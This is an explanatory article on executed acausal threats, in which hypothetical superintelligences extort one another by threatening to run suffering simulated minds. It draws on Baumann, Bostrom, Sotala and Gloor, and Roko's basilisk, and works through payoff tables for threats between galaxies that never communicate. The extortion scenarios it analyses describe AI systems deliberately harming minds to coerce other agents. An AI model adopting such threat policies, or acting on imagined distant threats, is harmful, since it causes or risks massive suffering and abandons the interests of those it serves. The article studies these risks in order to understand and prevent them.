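# Executed acausal threats and astronomical suffering

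## What an executed acausal threat is

An executed acausal threat is a threat that one agent makes against another without contacting it, and then carries out because it concludes that the other has refused. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and from a small body of research on the worst futures that advanced technology might bring. Many of the researchers hold suffering-focused views, meaning that they give more moral weight to preventing suffering than to creating goods. They fear that superintelligent agents, AI systems far more capable than any human, could threaten one another with suffering on an enormous scale and sometimes follow through. Nobody has observed such an event, and the concern rests on game theory, thought experiments and analogies with human conflict. Most of the literature deals with threats in general, whether or not the two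 sides can communicate.

### Threats and how they end

A threat is a declared or predictable policy by one agent, the threatener, of harming another, the target, unless the target does what the threatener wants. Carrying out the harm must also leave the threatener worse off. The definition includes this loss because an agent that gained from the harm anyway would have no reason to hold back in exchange for obedience.

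Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. This can end in four ways.

| Ending | Alice has | Bob has | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice never makes the threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
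| Bob obeys | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice drops the threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

Only the last ending produces the threatened harm. If Bob obeys, he loses money and other people may be tempted to try the same thing on him, but no money is destroyed. If Alice had threatened to create suffering instead of burning money, the first three endings would contain none of that suffering, unless she carried out part of the threat early to show that it was serious. Baumann mentions this tactic in another post, *Factors of extortion scenarios*. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out after the target refuses, or after the threatener comes to believe that the target has refused.

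Baumann's model treats a threat that is never made and a threat that is refused and then dropped as the same outcome, because the monetary payoffs are the same. Over a longer period they differ, because backing down makes the threatener's next threat less believable. Following through makes it more believable.

In Baumann's account, how much reason Alice has to threaten Bob depends on three ratios. The first is her possible gain divided by her possible loss, which is 1,000/500, or 2. The second is what Bob loses by obeying divided by the additional amount he would lose if she pressed the button, which is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. The third is the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice, which is 10,000/500, or 20. Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, the first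 would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, the second would rise to 9, and Bob might as well refuse and risk the harm.

These ratios describe how attractive the threat looks beforehand. Once Bob has refused, Alice chooses between keeping $10,000 and pressing a button that leaves her with $9,500. Pressing it gains her nothing from Bob, so any account of executed threats has to explain why she would press it.

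The line between a threat and other kinds of bargaining is blurred. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes them using a default, roughly what each agent would do if it pursued only its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. Extortion makes the target worse off than the default unless it hands something over. Retaliation harms both sides, but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side did. Baumann focuses on extortion for simplicity but finds retaliatory threats about as worrying. The definition of a threat above covers both, since a promise to retaliate is also a policy of costly harm.

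### Acausal reasoning

"Acausal" means working through each agent's reasoning about what the other would do, without any signal or physical influence between them. The usual introductory example is the prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of oneself.

In the ordinary version of the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, because it means going free instead of serving one year if the other stays silent, and serving five years instead of ten if the other confesses. Two suspects who reason this way both confess and serve five years each, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

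Now suppose that the second suspect is a perfect copy of the first, with the same memories and habits of thought, in an identical cell. The copy reasons exactly as the original does, so either both stay silent and serve one year each, or both confess and serve five years each. A suspect who sees this has a reason to stay silent, even though silence in one cell has no effect on what happens in the other. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a good reason, and the main decision theories differ on this question.

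An agent following causal decision theory picks the act with the best effects, so it confesses even against its copy. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, given what the choice reveals about others, so it stays silent. An agent following updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its own situation, even if the policy now makes it worse off.

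Exact copies are an extreme case. Two agents built in different places by different designers could still reason acausally about each other if each had a good enough model of how the other thinks. One could then threaten the other without sending a message. Suppose that Bob, thinking about what agents like Alice would do, works out that she has a policy of punishing refusal. He might comply without ever hearing from her. Alice might instead conclude that Bob would refuse, and punish him. Because she never receives an answer, the definition of an executed threat has to include refusals that the threatener only inferred, possibly wrongly.

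*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists the absence of communication as one way extortion might vary, but does not pursue it. It covers in more detail how acausal reasoning changes an agent's response to a threat. Baumann suggests that causal decision theorists would give in to threats that were credible enough, but might be unable to commit to carrying out their own threats, in which case their targets could ignore those threats. An evidential reasoner should refuse to pay if refusing makes it sufficiently likely that the threatener foresaw the refusal and never made the threat. An updateless agent might disregard any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

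The same kind of reasoning could also discourage agents from making threats. An agent might believe that if it extorts others, similar agents are more likely to extort it. An updateless agent could go further and reason that, before it knew its position, it was as likely to be a target as a threatener, and so refrain from extortion even after learning that it is the stronger party. Baumann adds the condition that the agent's decisions must correlate strongly enough with those of others. Acausal reasoning could therefore encourage or discourage threats, depending on facts about the agents that nobody yet knows.

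### Suffering risks

The suffering that such a threat might cause belongs to a wider category called s-risks, or suffering risks. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the common definition of s-risks as risks of events that would bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The preface to the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems uses a revised definition, in which "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only the suffering that people today can influence.

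The revision makes the standard relative to expected future suffering. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) instead requires the suffering to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, so even factory farming does not qualify. If humanity settled ten thousand planets and each came to hold as much suffering as Earth does now, that would pass Baumann's test. But someone who already expected a future of about that kind might not count it under the revised definition.

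Restricting attention to suffering that people can influence raises a problem specific to acausal threats. Because the universe is expanding, some regions will always be out of reach, and Baumann considers suffering there regrettable but not worth effort. He adds in a footnote that, on some decision theories, we may still affect such regions if our decisions correlate with decisions made there. Whether a threat carried out in an unreachable region could count as an s-risk therefore depends partly on which decision theory is right.

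Baumann sorts s-risks into three classes by how the suffering arises:

- *Incidental* s-risks are side effects. An agent pursues some goal efficiently, and suffering comes with the method. One of his examples is an AI system that runs very many detailed simulations to predict what other agents will do, where the simulated beings can suffer.
- *Agential* s-risks come from agents that harm others on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge, or in the course of an escalating conflict.
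- *Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. An example would be wild-animal suffering on a great many planets.

Executed threats belong to the agential class because an agent intends the harm. Baumann describes agents who threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes to force the other side to yield, and DiGiovanni describes AI systems that fail to reach a compromise and create suffering as a tactic. Unlike a sadist, the threatener need not care about suffering. It chooses suffering because the target cares about it, and the victims may be third parties, including simulated minds.

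Neither Baumann nor DiGiovanni claims to know how likely any of this is. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and warns that together they might be only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest being ones no one has thought of. DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct empirical evidence for s-risks, that most intelligent agents would have reasons to shape the future towards other goals, and that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

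### Who developed the concern

Most of this work comes from a small circle of people. The Foundational Research Institute dates from July 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Center on Long-Term Risk*, the name the institute took in March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained at the time that it had moved to London the previous year and now concentrated on building a research community around s-risks. Baumann wrote his posts on threats for a website devoted to s-risks. In one of them, *Research priorities for preventing threats*, he thanks the institute's researchers for making him aware of the issue's importance. The institute's own site published his *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), which proposes drawing threats towards a harmless added goal.

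The acausal side has a separate origin in work on cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* lists a 2017 paper by Caspar Oesterheld, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, about how agents might benefit one another without contact. The two lines of thought have since come together. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) puts "acausal safety" under the same heading as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents play a game that leave no party worse off, however the original game would have gone. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two research streams, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on how language models acquire undesirable personalities. The center's researchers keep some of their work on s-risks unpublished.

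### Three questions for every case

Judging any scenario of this kind requires asking why the threatener carries out the threat, how much suffering follows, and what would prevent it.

It is hard to explain why an agent would carry out a threat. *Research priorities for preventing threats* points out that if two agents could predict each other perfectly, they might never have a reason to do so. A threatener would not need to act if it foresaw obedience, and would have no reason to threaten if it foresaw refusal. Execution seems to require some failure of prediction or some commitment that binds an agent to a policy even when it would later prefer otherwise. A reader's comment below the post suggests one way this could happen, in which an agent declares that it will threaten regardless and makes this believable by refusing to examine what kind of agent it is dealing with.

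There are no measurements of the amount of suffering. Baumann leaves open what share of the expected harm comes from extortion and what share from retaliation, whether humans or AI systems would make the worst threats, and whether serious threats are too unlikely to matter much. His ratios give one reason to doubt that threateners would always choose the largest threat available. If a threat twice as big takes twice the resources to carry out, the threatener has more to lose for the same possible gain. He would like to see this worked out formally.

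Trying to prevent a threat can make the outcome worse if it fails. Suppose Bob gets a button too, one that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, more than the $1,000 she hopes to gain, so she probably won't threaten Bob. If she threatens him and presses her button anyway, they lose $13,500 in total instead of $10,500.

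In *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures*, Baumann argues that, other things being equal, changing how a randomly chosen agent responds to threats matters about as much as making it less inclined to threaten, because every executed threat involves a threatener and a target. He compares this with war, where the expected number of deaths is the same whether one adds up each soldier's expected kills or each soldier's chance of dying. The argument assumes that the agent is chosen at random. If most threats come from AI systems whose goals conflict with their designers' wishes, and the designers have little influence over those systems, then changing how the systems they can shape respond to threats matters more than making those systems less inclined to threaten.

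## Threats to harm simulated minds

A threatener can harm others whom the target cares about instead of the target itself, and those victims might be simulated minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom on mind crime

Chapter 8 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe even when its goals look harmless. One is "mind crime", Bostrom's name for serious wrongs that an AI commits inside its own computations. Bostrom thinks events inside a computer could come to matter morally in themselves, because a very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious. People normally assume that such events matter only through their effects outside the computer.

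In Bostrom's main example, an AI creates trillions of conscious simulations to understand human psychology. It puts them in simulated surroundings, studies how they react and destroys them when it has nothing more to learn from them. Bostrom says this might be equivalent to genocide, possibly with far more victims than any genocide in history. The example involves no threat, and in Baumann's terms the harm would be incidental.

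Bostrom mentions threats in only one sentence, at the end of his discussion. He writes that a superintelligence might "threaten to mistreat, or commit to reward, sentient simulations" to blackmail or encourage agents outside it. He gives no worked example and does not explain who the outside agents are or whether the AI can communicate with them. The passage is about threats in general, so the reader has to extend it to acausal threats.

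The same sentence mentions that simulations can also be used to make outside observers unsure whether they are themselves simulated. Such an observer has a reason to please whoever might be running the simulation, even if no third party is in danger.

An AI that controls many computers could threaten another agent who cares about suffering. Its policy would be to run many simulated minds in painful conditions unless the agent makes some concession. If the agent refuses and the AI follows through, the AI loses the computing time and the minds suffer.

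Alice needs a button that reaches Bob's money to carry out her threat to burn it, whereas the AI needs only its own computers to harm simulated minds. The AI could therefore make an acausal threat against an agent in a part of the universe that it can never reach. The threat works only if that agent objects to suffering wherever it happens, including in places the agent will never observe.

Predicting the target could create victims too. In an endnote to the passage, Bostrom asks how hard it would be to predict a human-like being accurately without simulating its brain in so much detail that the simulation is conscious. If accurate prediction requires a conscious simulation, a threatener that never hears from its targets might create conscious minds just by working out how the targets would respond. Any suffering in those minds would be mind crime, but it wouldn't be an executed threat.

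### Sotala and Gloor's account

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor 2017), from the Foundational Research Institute, discusses the subject of Bostrom's sentence at greater length. It defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far, and it connects three kinds of s-risk with superintelligence. The first is mind crime. The second is suffering in worker programs that an AI has built to feel pain because pain controls them efficiently. The third is an AI that gets human values almost right but makes a mistake that fills the future with suffering.

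They list four routes to mind crime:

- The AI cares only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like theirs, and ignores everything else in its simulations.
- The AI places no value on avoiding suffering and runs whatever simulations are useful to it.
- The AI's creators tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some of those people use it for cruelty.
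- The AI comes into conflict with another actor that disvalues suffering, and creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort it.

Only the extortion route involves a threat. Bostrom's AI threatens to mistreat minds, while Sotala and Gloor's creates minds that are already suffering, so some of the harm would happen even if the other actor gave in. The list omits how the conflict began and whether the two sides can communicate.

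Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks as a whole are about as probable as extinction, a stronger claim than DiGiovanni's view that the worst s-risks are much less likely. They base this on there being several plausible routes to s-risks, and they give no probability for extortion in particular. Extortion also requires at least two powerful actors. If a single AI controlled everything within reach, any actor it wanted to extort would have to be beyond its reach, so the threat would have to be acausal.

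Sotala and Gloor also discuss extortion in replying to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future. Shulman (2012) imagined civilizations using some of their resources to arrange matter so that it produces as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If the two take equal resources to produce, even a weak general preference for pleasure would lead to more pleasure than suffering. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilization might still create the suffering to extort agents that want to reduce it. They conclude that this makes astronomical suffering more likely, even if happiness elsewhere outweighs it. That happiness would do little to reassure someone who gives suffering extra weight.

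### How large the harm could be

Simulated minds would be much easier to multiply than living victims. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software can quickly make exact copies of itself as long as there is hardware to run them, so a population of digital minds could grow exponentially until something else limited it. Comparable growth in a human population takes centuries.

The minds could also run fast and for a long time. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain has a thousand years of experience in one year. It also uses about a thousand times as much computation per second as it would at human speed, so running faster doesn't increase the amount of experience that a given amount of computation produces. It does leave other agents less time to intervene. Running the minds for longer increases the total experience, for as long as the energy lasts.

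Sotala and Gloor cite a 2003 paper by Bostrom for the possibility that one star could support 10^25 minds, or ten trillion trillion. An estimate like this divides the computation a star could power by the computation one mind needs. For example, assuming 10^42 operations per second for the star and 10^17 for each mind gives 10^25. The figure for the star depends on machinery that captures most of its energy, which nobody has built. The figure for the mind depends on the assumption that we know how much of a brain's activity a simulation would have to reproduce.

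Suppose also that about 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 40 years each. The table shows what different shares of the star's computing power would support if the minds ran at human speed.

| Share of the star's computing power | Minds running at once | Minds for each human who ever lived | Time to match all human experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10^25 | 100 trillion | 13 millionths of a second |
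| One millionth | 10^19 | 100 million | 13 seconds |
| One trillionth | 10^13 | 100 | about five months |

Even if a mind needed a million times more computation than assumed, and the star supplied a million times less, the whole star would still support 10^13 minds at once, about a hundred for every human who has ever lived.

The table accounts for the number of minds and for time, but not for how badly the minds suffer. Most human experience has not been severe suffering, so minds in constant severe suffering would pass the human total sooner than the table suggests. However, Sotala and Gloor's definition covers all suffering on Earth, including that of animals, and they cite an estimate of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012 alone. Including animals increases the total to be exceeded by an amount nobody has measured. Philosophers also disagree about whether running exactly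 the same mind twice produces twice the suffering, although a threatener could avoid this problem by making each copy slightly different.

A threatener might not want to make threats on this scale. By Baumann's second ratio, a threat only has to be worse for the target than giving in, so a threatener that wants something small can make a small threat. Astronomical threats would make sense when the demand is also astronomical, such as a share of a galaxy. The amount of suffering to expect therefore depends on how much is at stake between the two agents, as well as on how many simulated minds a star could power.

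### Whether a computation can suffer

The table describes suffering only if computations can suffer, and some theories of consciousness suggest that they can. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this view, and *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) lists him among those who thought AI consciousness possible in principle. Global workspace theory says that information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many of its processes at once. Higher-order theories say that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. A sufficiently faithful simulation of a brain would have both features.

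Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), it may be even more favorable to machine consciousness, since it implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. But the theory applies to the physical machine, not the program, so a threatener who accepted it would have to build suitable hardware as well as write the right software.

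On other views, ordinary computation is not enough for consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that consciousness needs quantum processes inside brain cells. If he is right, a threatener would need machines that reproduce those processes, and the figure of 10^17 operations per second would be a poor guide to the resources needed. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives special weight to how living systems are organised. If only living things can be conscious, a threatener would have to grow its victims and would lose most of the advantage of fast, easy copying.

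*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that simulating a subject does not automatically create one. It proposes that a subject exists where one continuing physical process makes its own discriminations between alternatives and cannot escape their consequences when it makes later ones. A program that only describes a suffering person might therefore contain nobody who suffers. The paper presents this theory as a conjecture, and none of its four conditions mentions living tissue, so it does not obviously rule out a machine being a subject.

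Its argument about evidence creates a more practical difficulty for a threatener. AI systems trained on human writing have learned from many descriptions of pain, so a system could well talk convincingly about its pain whether or not it feels any. To prove that its simulations were suffering, a threatener would need more evidence than their screams or words. If the two agents never communicate, the target sees no simulation at all and has to estimate both how likely the threatener is to run the minds and how likely those minds are to suffer.

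Experts are divided. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in early 2025, mostly researchers on AI or digital minds, philosophers and forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and covered only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and 65% that someone will have created one by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind most likely to support experience, and these are the closest to what Bostrom describes. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already find the subject important. The survey also asked only about minds created by a civilization that began on Earth, so the dates don't apply to a distant threatener, though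 the estimate of whether digital minds are possible would still apply.

A larger survey of AI researchers produced a similar forecast for 2100. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median estimates were a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed, 25% that they would exist by 2034 and 70% that they would by 2100. The median chance that they never would was 10%, but the mean was about 29% because some respondents thought it very likely.

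*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems are conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. The question was about AI systems in 2020, so the answers are weak evidence about whether a detailed simulation of a human brain would be conscious.

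All three surveys collected opinions about a question nobody knows how to test. Their questions were also about experience or consciousness in general. A mind might be conscious without being able to suffer severely, so the chance that a threatener could build a mind that suffers severely is no higher than the chance that it could build a conscious one, and may be lower.

A threatener needs only some kind of computation that can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that because nobody is trying to create suffering in worker programs, it will be common there only if simple algorithms can suffer. If suffering needs a very specific design, accidental cases become rarer, but a superintelligent threatener could look for that design and copy it.

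The threat can work if the target believes that simulations suffer, even if they don't, in which case carrying it out harms nobody. A target that wrongly believes they don't suffer will ignore the threat. The suffering happens when simulations can suffer, the threatener expects the target to care, and the target refuses or seems to refuse.

### Resources and the target's values

No one today could carry out a threat on this scale. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent expected digital minds to have as much collective capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. That is about a hundredth of the number of people who have ever lived. Larger threats would come from agents that control whole stars. Using a millionth of one star for an hour would hardly matter to an agent with a galaxy, so simulated suffering could give it a very high ratio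 of harm to resources used, the third of Baumann's ratios. This does not explain why the agent would carry out the threat once the target had refused.

The threat also works only if the target cares about the suffering of distant minds. It would be pointless against an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. Agents that care about suffering differ in how far they would go to prevent it. Sotala and Gloor say that a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept enormous suffering in exchange for even more happiness. Such an agent might therefore refuse a demand if meeting it meant giving up too many happy lives. An agent that gives suffering more weight would find the same threat harder to resist, unless it had a policy of refusing all threats.

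Threats to harm simulated minds may not easily sway people today. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median answer was 65% among AI researchers and 67% among the American public. Respondents also supported protecting such systems much less than protecting animals or the environment. An AI that learned its values from people like these might ignore a threat against minds it thought only 20% likely to be conscious. A threatener could respond by simulating humans, or copies of particular people the target wanted to protect.

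An agent that weighs harms by their probability would be more vulnerable to such threats. Bostrom argues in the same endnote that even a small chance of suffering deserves serious weight when the number of minds is very large. If a threatener ran 10^19 minds and the target gave each a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be 10^17, about a million times the number of humans who have ever lived. An agent could weigh harms this way for good moral reasons and be easier to threaten because of it.

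Sotala and Gloor see a similar problem in one of their own AI safety proposals, which is to give an AI a simple fallback goal that would take over if its main goal turned out to be faulty. If several superintelligences existed and one had a fallback goal like reducing suffering, the others would have an incentive to create large amounts of suffering to control it.

Sotala and Gloor also describe a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, to design an AI that never contains a full description of human values. Such an AI would lack the information to work out which outcomes people consider worse than death. Sotala and Gloor think this would make other actors less likely to create suffering to extort the AI. It would also make the AI less able to recognise such suffering when it had another cause.

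## A threat between superintelligences that never meet

Bostrom does not explain how an AI could threaten an agent it cannot contact. Suppose two superintelligences control galaxies so far apart that no signal from one will ever reach the other, because the universe is expanding. One, the threatener, wants as many paperclips as possible and does not care where they are. The other, the target, wants as little suffering as possible, wherever it happens. A threat between them could go like this.

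1. Each works out what the other is probably like. Neither can observe the other, so each starts from what it knows about physics, evolution and the ways civilizations build AI. It asks what kinds of superintelligence are likely to exist and how each kind makes decisions.
2. The threatener adopts a policy. For every agent like the target that declines to make paperclips, it will run a certain number of suffering simulated minds on its own computers.
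3. The target, reasoning about agents like the threatener, infers that some of them have such a policy.
4. The target decides whether to spend some of its own galaxy's resources on paperclips. Nothing travels between the galaxies, and the threatener benefits only because it values paperclips it will never see.
5. The threatener works out what the target probably decided. If it concludes that the target refused, it runs the minds.

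The threatener, like the target, has to care about places it will never observe. If it wanted paperclips only in its own galaxy, it would gain nothing if a target elsewhere obeyed.

### One target

Suppose, for illustration, that obeying the threat moves 10 units of value from the target to the threatener. Carrying it out uses computing time worth 1 unit to the threatener and leaves the target 100 units worse off.

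| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target obeys | +10 | −10 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −100 |

A threatener that is sure the target will refuse gains nothing by threatening, since it gets 0 if it drops the threat and −1 if it carries it out. If it is sure the target will obey, it expects to gain 10 without having to run the minds. As Baumann's point about perfect prediction implies, a threat is carried out only if the threatener is unsure or mistaken about how the target will respond.

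The target is unsure too, because it does not know whether any such threatener exists. It loses 10 if it obeys, and 100 if it refuses and the threatener runs the minds. On these numbers, obeying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that the threat is carried out by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose the target thinks there is a 30% chance that the threatener would carry out the threat after a refusal. If obeying removed that chance entirely, the target would lose 10 instead of an expected 30. But the threatener has to guess what the target did, and it may guess wrong. If obeying still left a 25% chance that the threat is carried out, the expected loss would be 35, and the target would do better to refuse. Targets that know a threatener guesses badly therefore have little reason to obey it.

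### Many targets

Now suppose the threatener faces 1,000 targets and doesn't know which of them would obey. It adopts a binding policy of threatening all of them and punishing every refusal. If a fraction *p* of the targets obey, its average gain per target is

10*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1.

This is above zero when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The policy has to be binding because the threatener would otherwise save 1 unit on each refusal by doing nothing, and targets that could foresee this would refuse.

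| Targets that obey, out of 1,000 | Gained from obedience | Spent on executions | Threatener's net result | Executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 500 | 950 | −450 | 950 |
| 90 | 900 | 910 | −10 | 910 |
| 91 | 910 | 909 | +1 | 909 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 800 | +1,200 | 800 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 500 | +4,500 | 500 |

A threatener that knew how many targets would obey would make no threats in the first three cases. With 91 obedient targets, it would make the threats and carry out about nine in ten of them. The targets would lose 91,810 units in total so that the threatener could gain 1. Whenever between 1 in 11 and half of the targets obey, the threatener gains overall but carries out most of its threats. A threatener that overestimated obedience would do even more harm. If it expected 200 targets to obey and only 20 did, it would carry out 980 threats and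 lose 780 units.

This example is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of distant superintelligences would obey or how much a threatener would lose by executing the threat. The threshold share is that loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain from obedience. In terms of Baumann's first ratio, possible gain divided by possible loss, the threshold is 1 / (ratio + 1). The ratio here is 10, so the threshold is 1 in 11. Alice's ratio was 2, so she would need more than one Bob in three to pay. The harm to the target isn't in the formula, so it affects the threatener's decision only by changing how many targets obey and how much the threatener loses by executing the threat.

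The calculation also assumes that the threatener doesn't know who will refuse when it adopts the policy, but knows who refused when it punishes. With an ordinary threat, the threatener finds out when the target says no. Here it has to work out who refused, and if it can do that afterwards, it could have done it beforehand and threatened only the agents that would obey. It might still adopt the policy before working this out, if it is racing to commit first. Or it might never learn what individual targets chose, and instead punish by running a number of minds that matches its estimate of how many refused. In that case a single target's choice would hardly change the total, unless many other targets reasoned the same way and made the same choice.

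Threats against a group cause trouble even for agents that refuse on principle to give in. *Blackmail, continued*, a 2014 post on the community blog LessWrong, gives the example of an American prosecutor who piles up charges to make defendants accept a plea bargain. This works only if the prosecutor occasionally tries a defendant who rejected the offer and obtains a severe sentence. If every defendant were known to refuse, the prosecutor would have no reason to inflate the charges. If only some refuse, refusing doesn't protect them, and they may be the ones given severe sentences to frighten the others.

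The same thing happens among the 1,000 targets. Suppose 200 would obey, so the threatener carries out 800 threats. If 50 of the 200 became refusers, the threatener would still gain from the policy and would carry out 850. If 109 became refusers, it would carry out 909. With one more refuser, the threatener would no longer gain, and a threatener that knew this would make no threats. Persuading agents to refuse would therefore increase the harm up to that threshold and then end it.

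Refusers could escape earlier if the threatener could recognize them and leave them out. But a reader's comment below *Blackmail, continued* points out that the other targets would also have to understand that the threatener can tell refusers apart. Otherwise they might see refusers go unpunished and expect the same for themselves. Superintelligences might manage this better than defendants, since each could in principle reason about the others' designs. Even so, the comment implies that a refuser's safety depends on what the threatener and the other targets can work out, as well as on its own resolve.

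### What distance changes

Alice might be arrested for threatening Bob. Bob might bargain her down to $500, or show her a contract that forbids him to pay. Between the two galaxies, no court can reach the threatener, the target can't make a counter-offer, and neither can show the other evidence about itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that powerful AI systems might make credible commitments by using subagents that must follow auditable instructions. A target in another galaxy couldn't do the audit, so it would have to work out from first principles that agents of a certain kind make such commitments.

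Distance also removes an ordinary reason for carrying out threats, which is to frighten others. A harsh sentence makes other defendants who hear about it more likely to settle, but no other target will ever learn that the threatener ran the minds it threatened to run. Targets can respond only to the policy they infer, so carrying out the threat matters only because they might recognize a policy of not doing so as a bluff.

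The threatener may have far more targets if it also considers distant agents. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from the idea that we probably live in a very large universe or a multiverse, and argues that if we take into account the values of similar agents elsewhere, it becomes more likely that they do the same for us. The paper is about cooperation, but a threatener could reason about the same agents. An AI on Earth might have a handful of rivals worth threatening, but an enormous number of targets if it counted every superintelligence it could reason about. The gain of 11*p* − 1 is per target, so the threatener's total gain and the number of executions would both grow with the number of targets, until it ran out of resources for punishing refusals.

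An AI with no local rival would also be exposed, because it could infer a threat from far away. It could obey or refuse, and it could make acausal threats of its own. DiGiovanni writes that the first AI able to outcompete other AIs and lock in its goals could put the world into a very long-lasting state. If that AI were disposed to give in to distant threats, the disposition might last just as long. Agreements and inspections among AI developers on Earth could help against such a threat only by influencing how the AI makes decisions and what it cares about.

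### Roko's post

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted the first well-known version of an acausal threat to the blog LessWrong. The threat involved two agents separated by time. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* describes his argument and how others replied. The name refers to a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and it stuck because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

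Roko imagined a future superintelligence built to promote human values. It might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about risks to human survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing those risks. People who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good future more likely. Roko took this as a reason not to build such an AI.

The argument requires an earlier agent that knows a later agent's program. Suppose the program makes the later agent do things the earlier agent likes if the earlier agent left it a large sum of money, and things the earlier agent dislikes otherwise. The earlier agent can learn this before the later agent exists, so it has a reason to leave the money. This is easier to arrange than a threat between galaxies because the money reaches the later agent, which can check whether it arrived, so only the threat has to work without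 a signal.

Most readers rejected the argument, objecting that the later agent would have no reason to follow through. By the time it exists, the earlier agent has already complied or not, and punishment would use up resources without changing that. With the numbers above, the later agent would spend 1 unit and gain nothing. An agent that follows causal decision theory would reason this way, and the earlier agent could discover this by reading the later agent's program.

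Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, wrote in 2014 that this reply depends on causal decision theory. Theories that recommend staying silent in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself might also give a later agent a reason to punish. Yudkowsky still thought Roko's argument failed, for two other reasons.

One obstacle is that the earlier agent has to understand the later one in great detail. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target even by trying. People still worry about being targeted, and *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post meant to reassure them, reports that the site's moderators hear from a new user with such fears about once a month. The obstacle is much weaker for two superintelligences, which might be able to reason about each other in the necessary detail.

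The other obstacle, which also applies to superintelligences, is bluffing. Yudkowsky pointed out that a threatener would much rather have its target believe the threat than spend anything on carrying it out. In the example with 200 obedient targets, a threatener whose targets simply believed it would keep all 2,000 units instead of 1,200. A target therefore has reason to obey only if it understands the threatener well enough to rule out a bluff. For a threat to end in execution, at least some targets must be able to detect bluffs, while the threatener can't tell which targets will refuse. These circumstances are narrower than the arithmetic suggests, but they could arise if threateners' policies were simple and targets varied a great deal, or if the threatener committed itself early.

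Yudkowsky asked why a target would try to understand a threatener well enough to give it a motive to threaten. In 2010 he had already advised people not to think about distant blackmailers in that much detail. A superintelligence might find this advice hard to follow, because it could learn about threateners while studying distant civilizations for other reasons.

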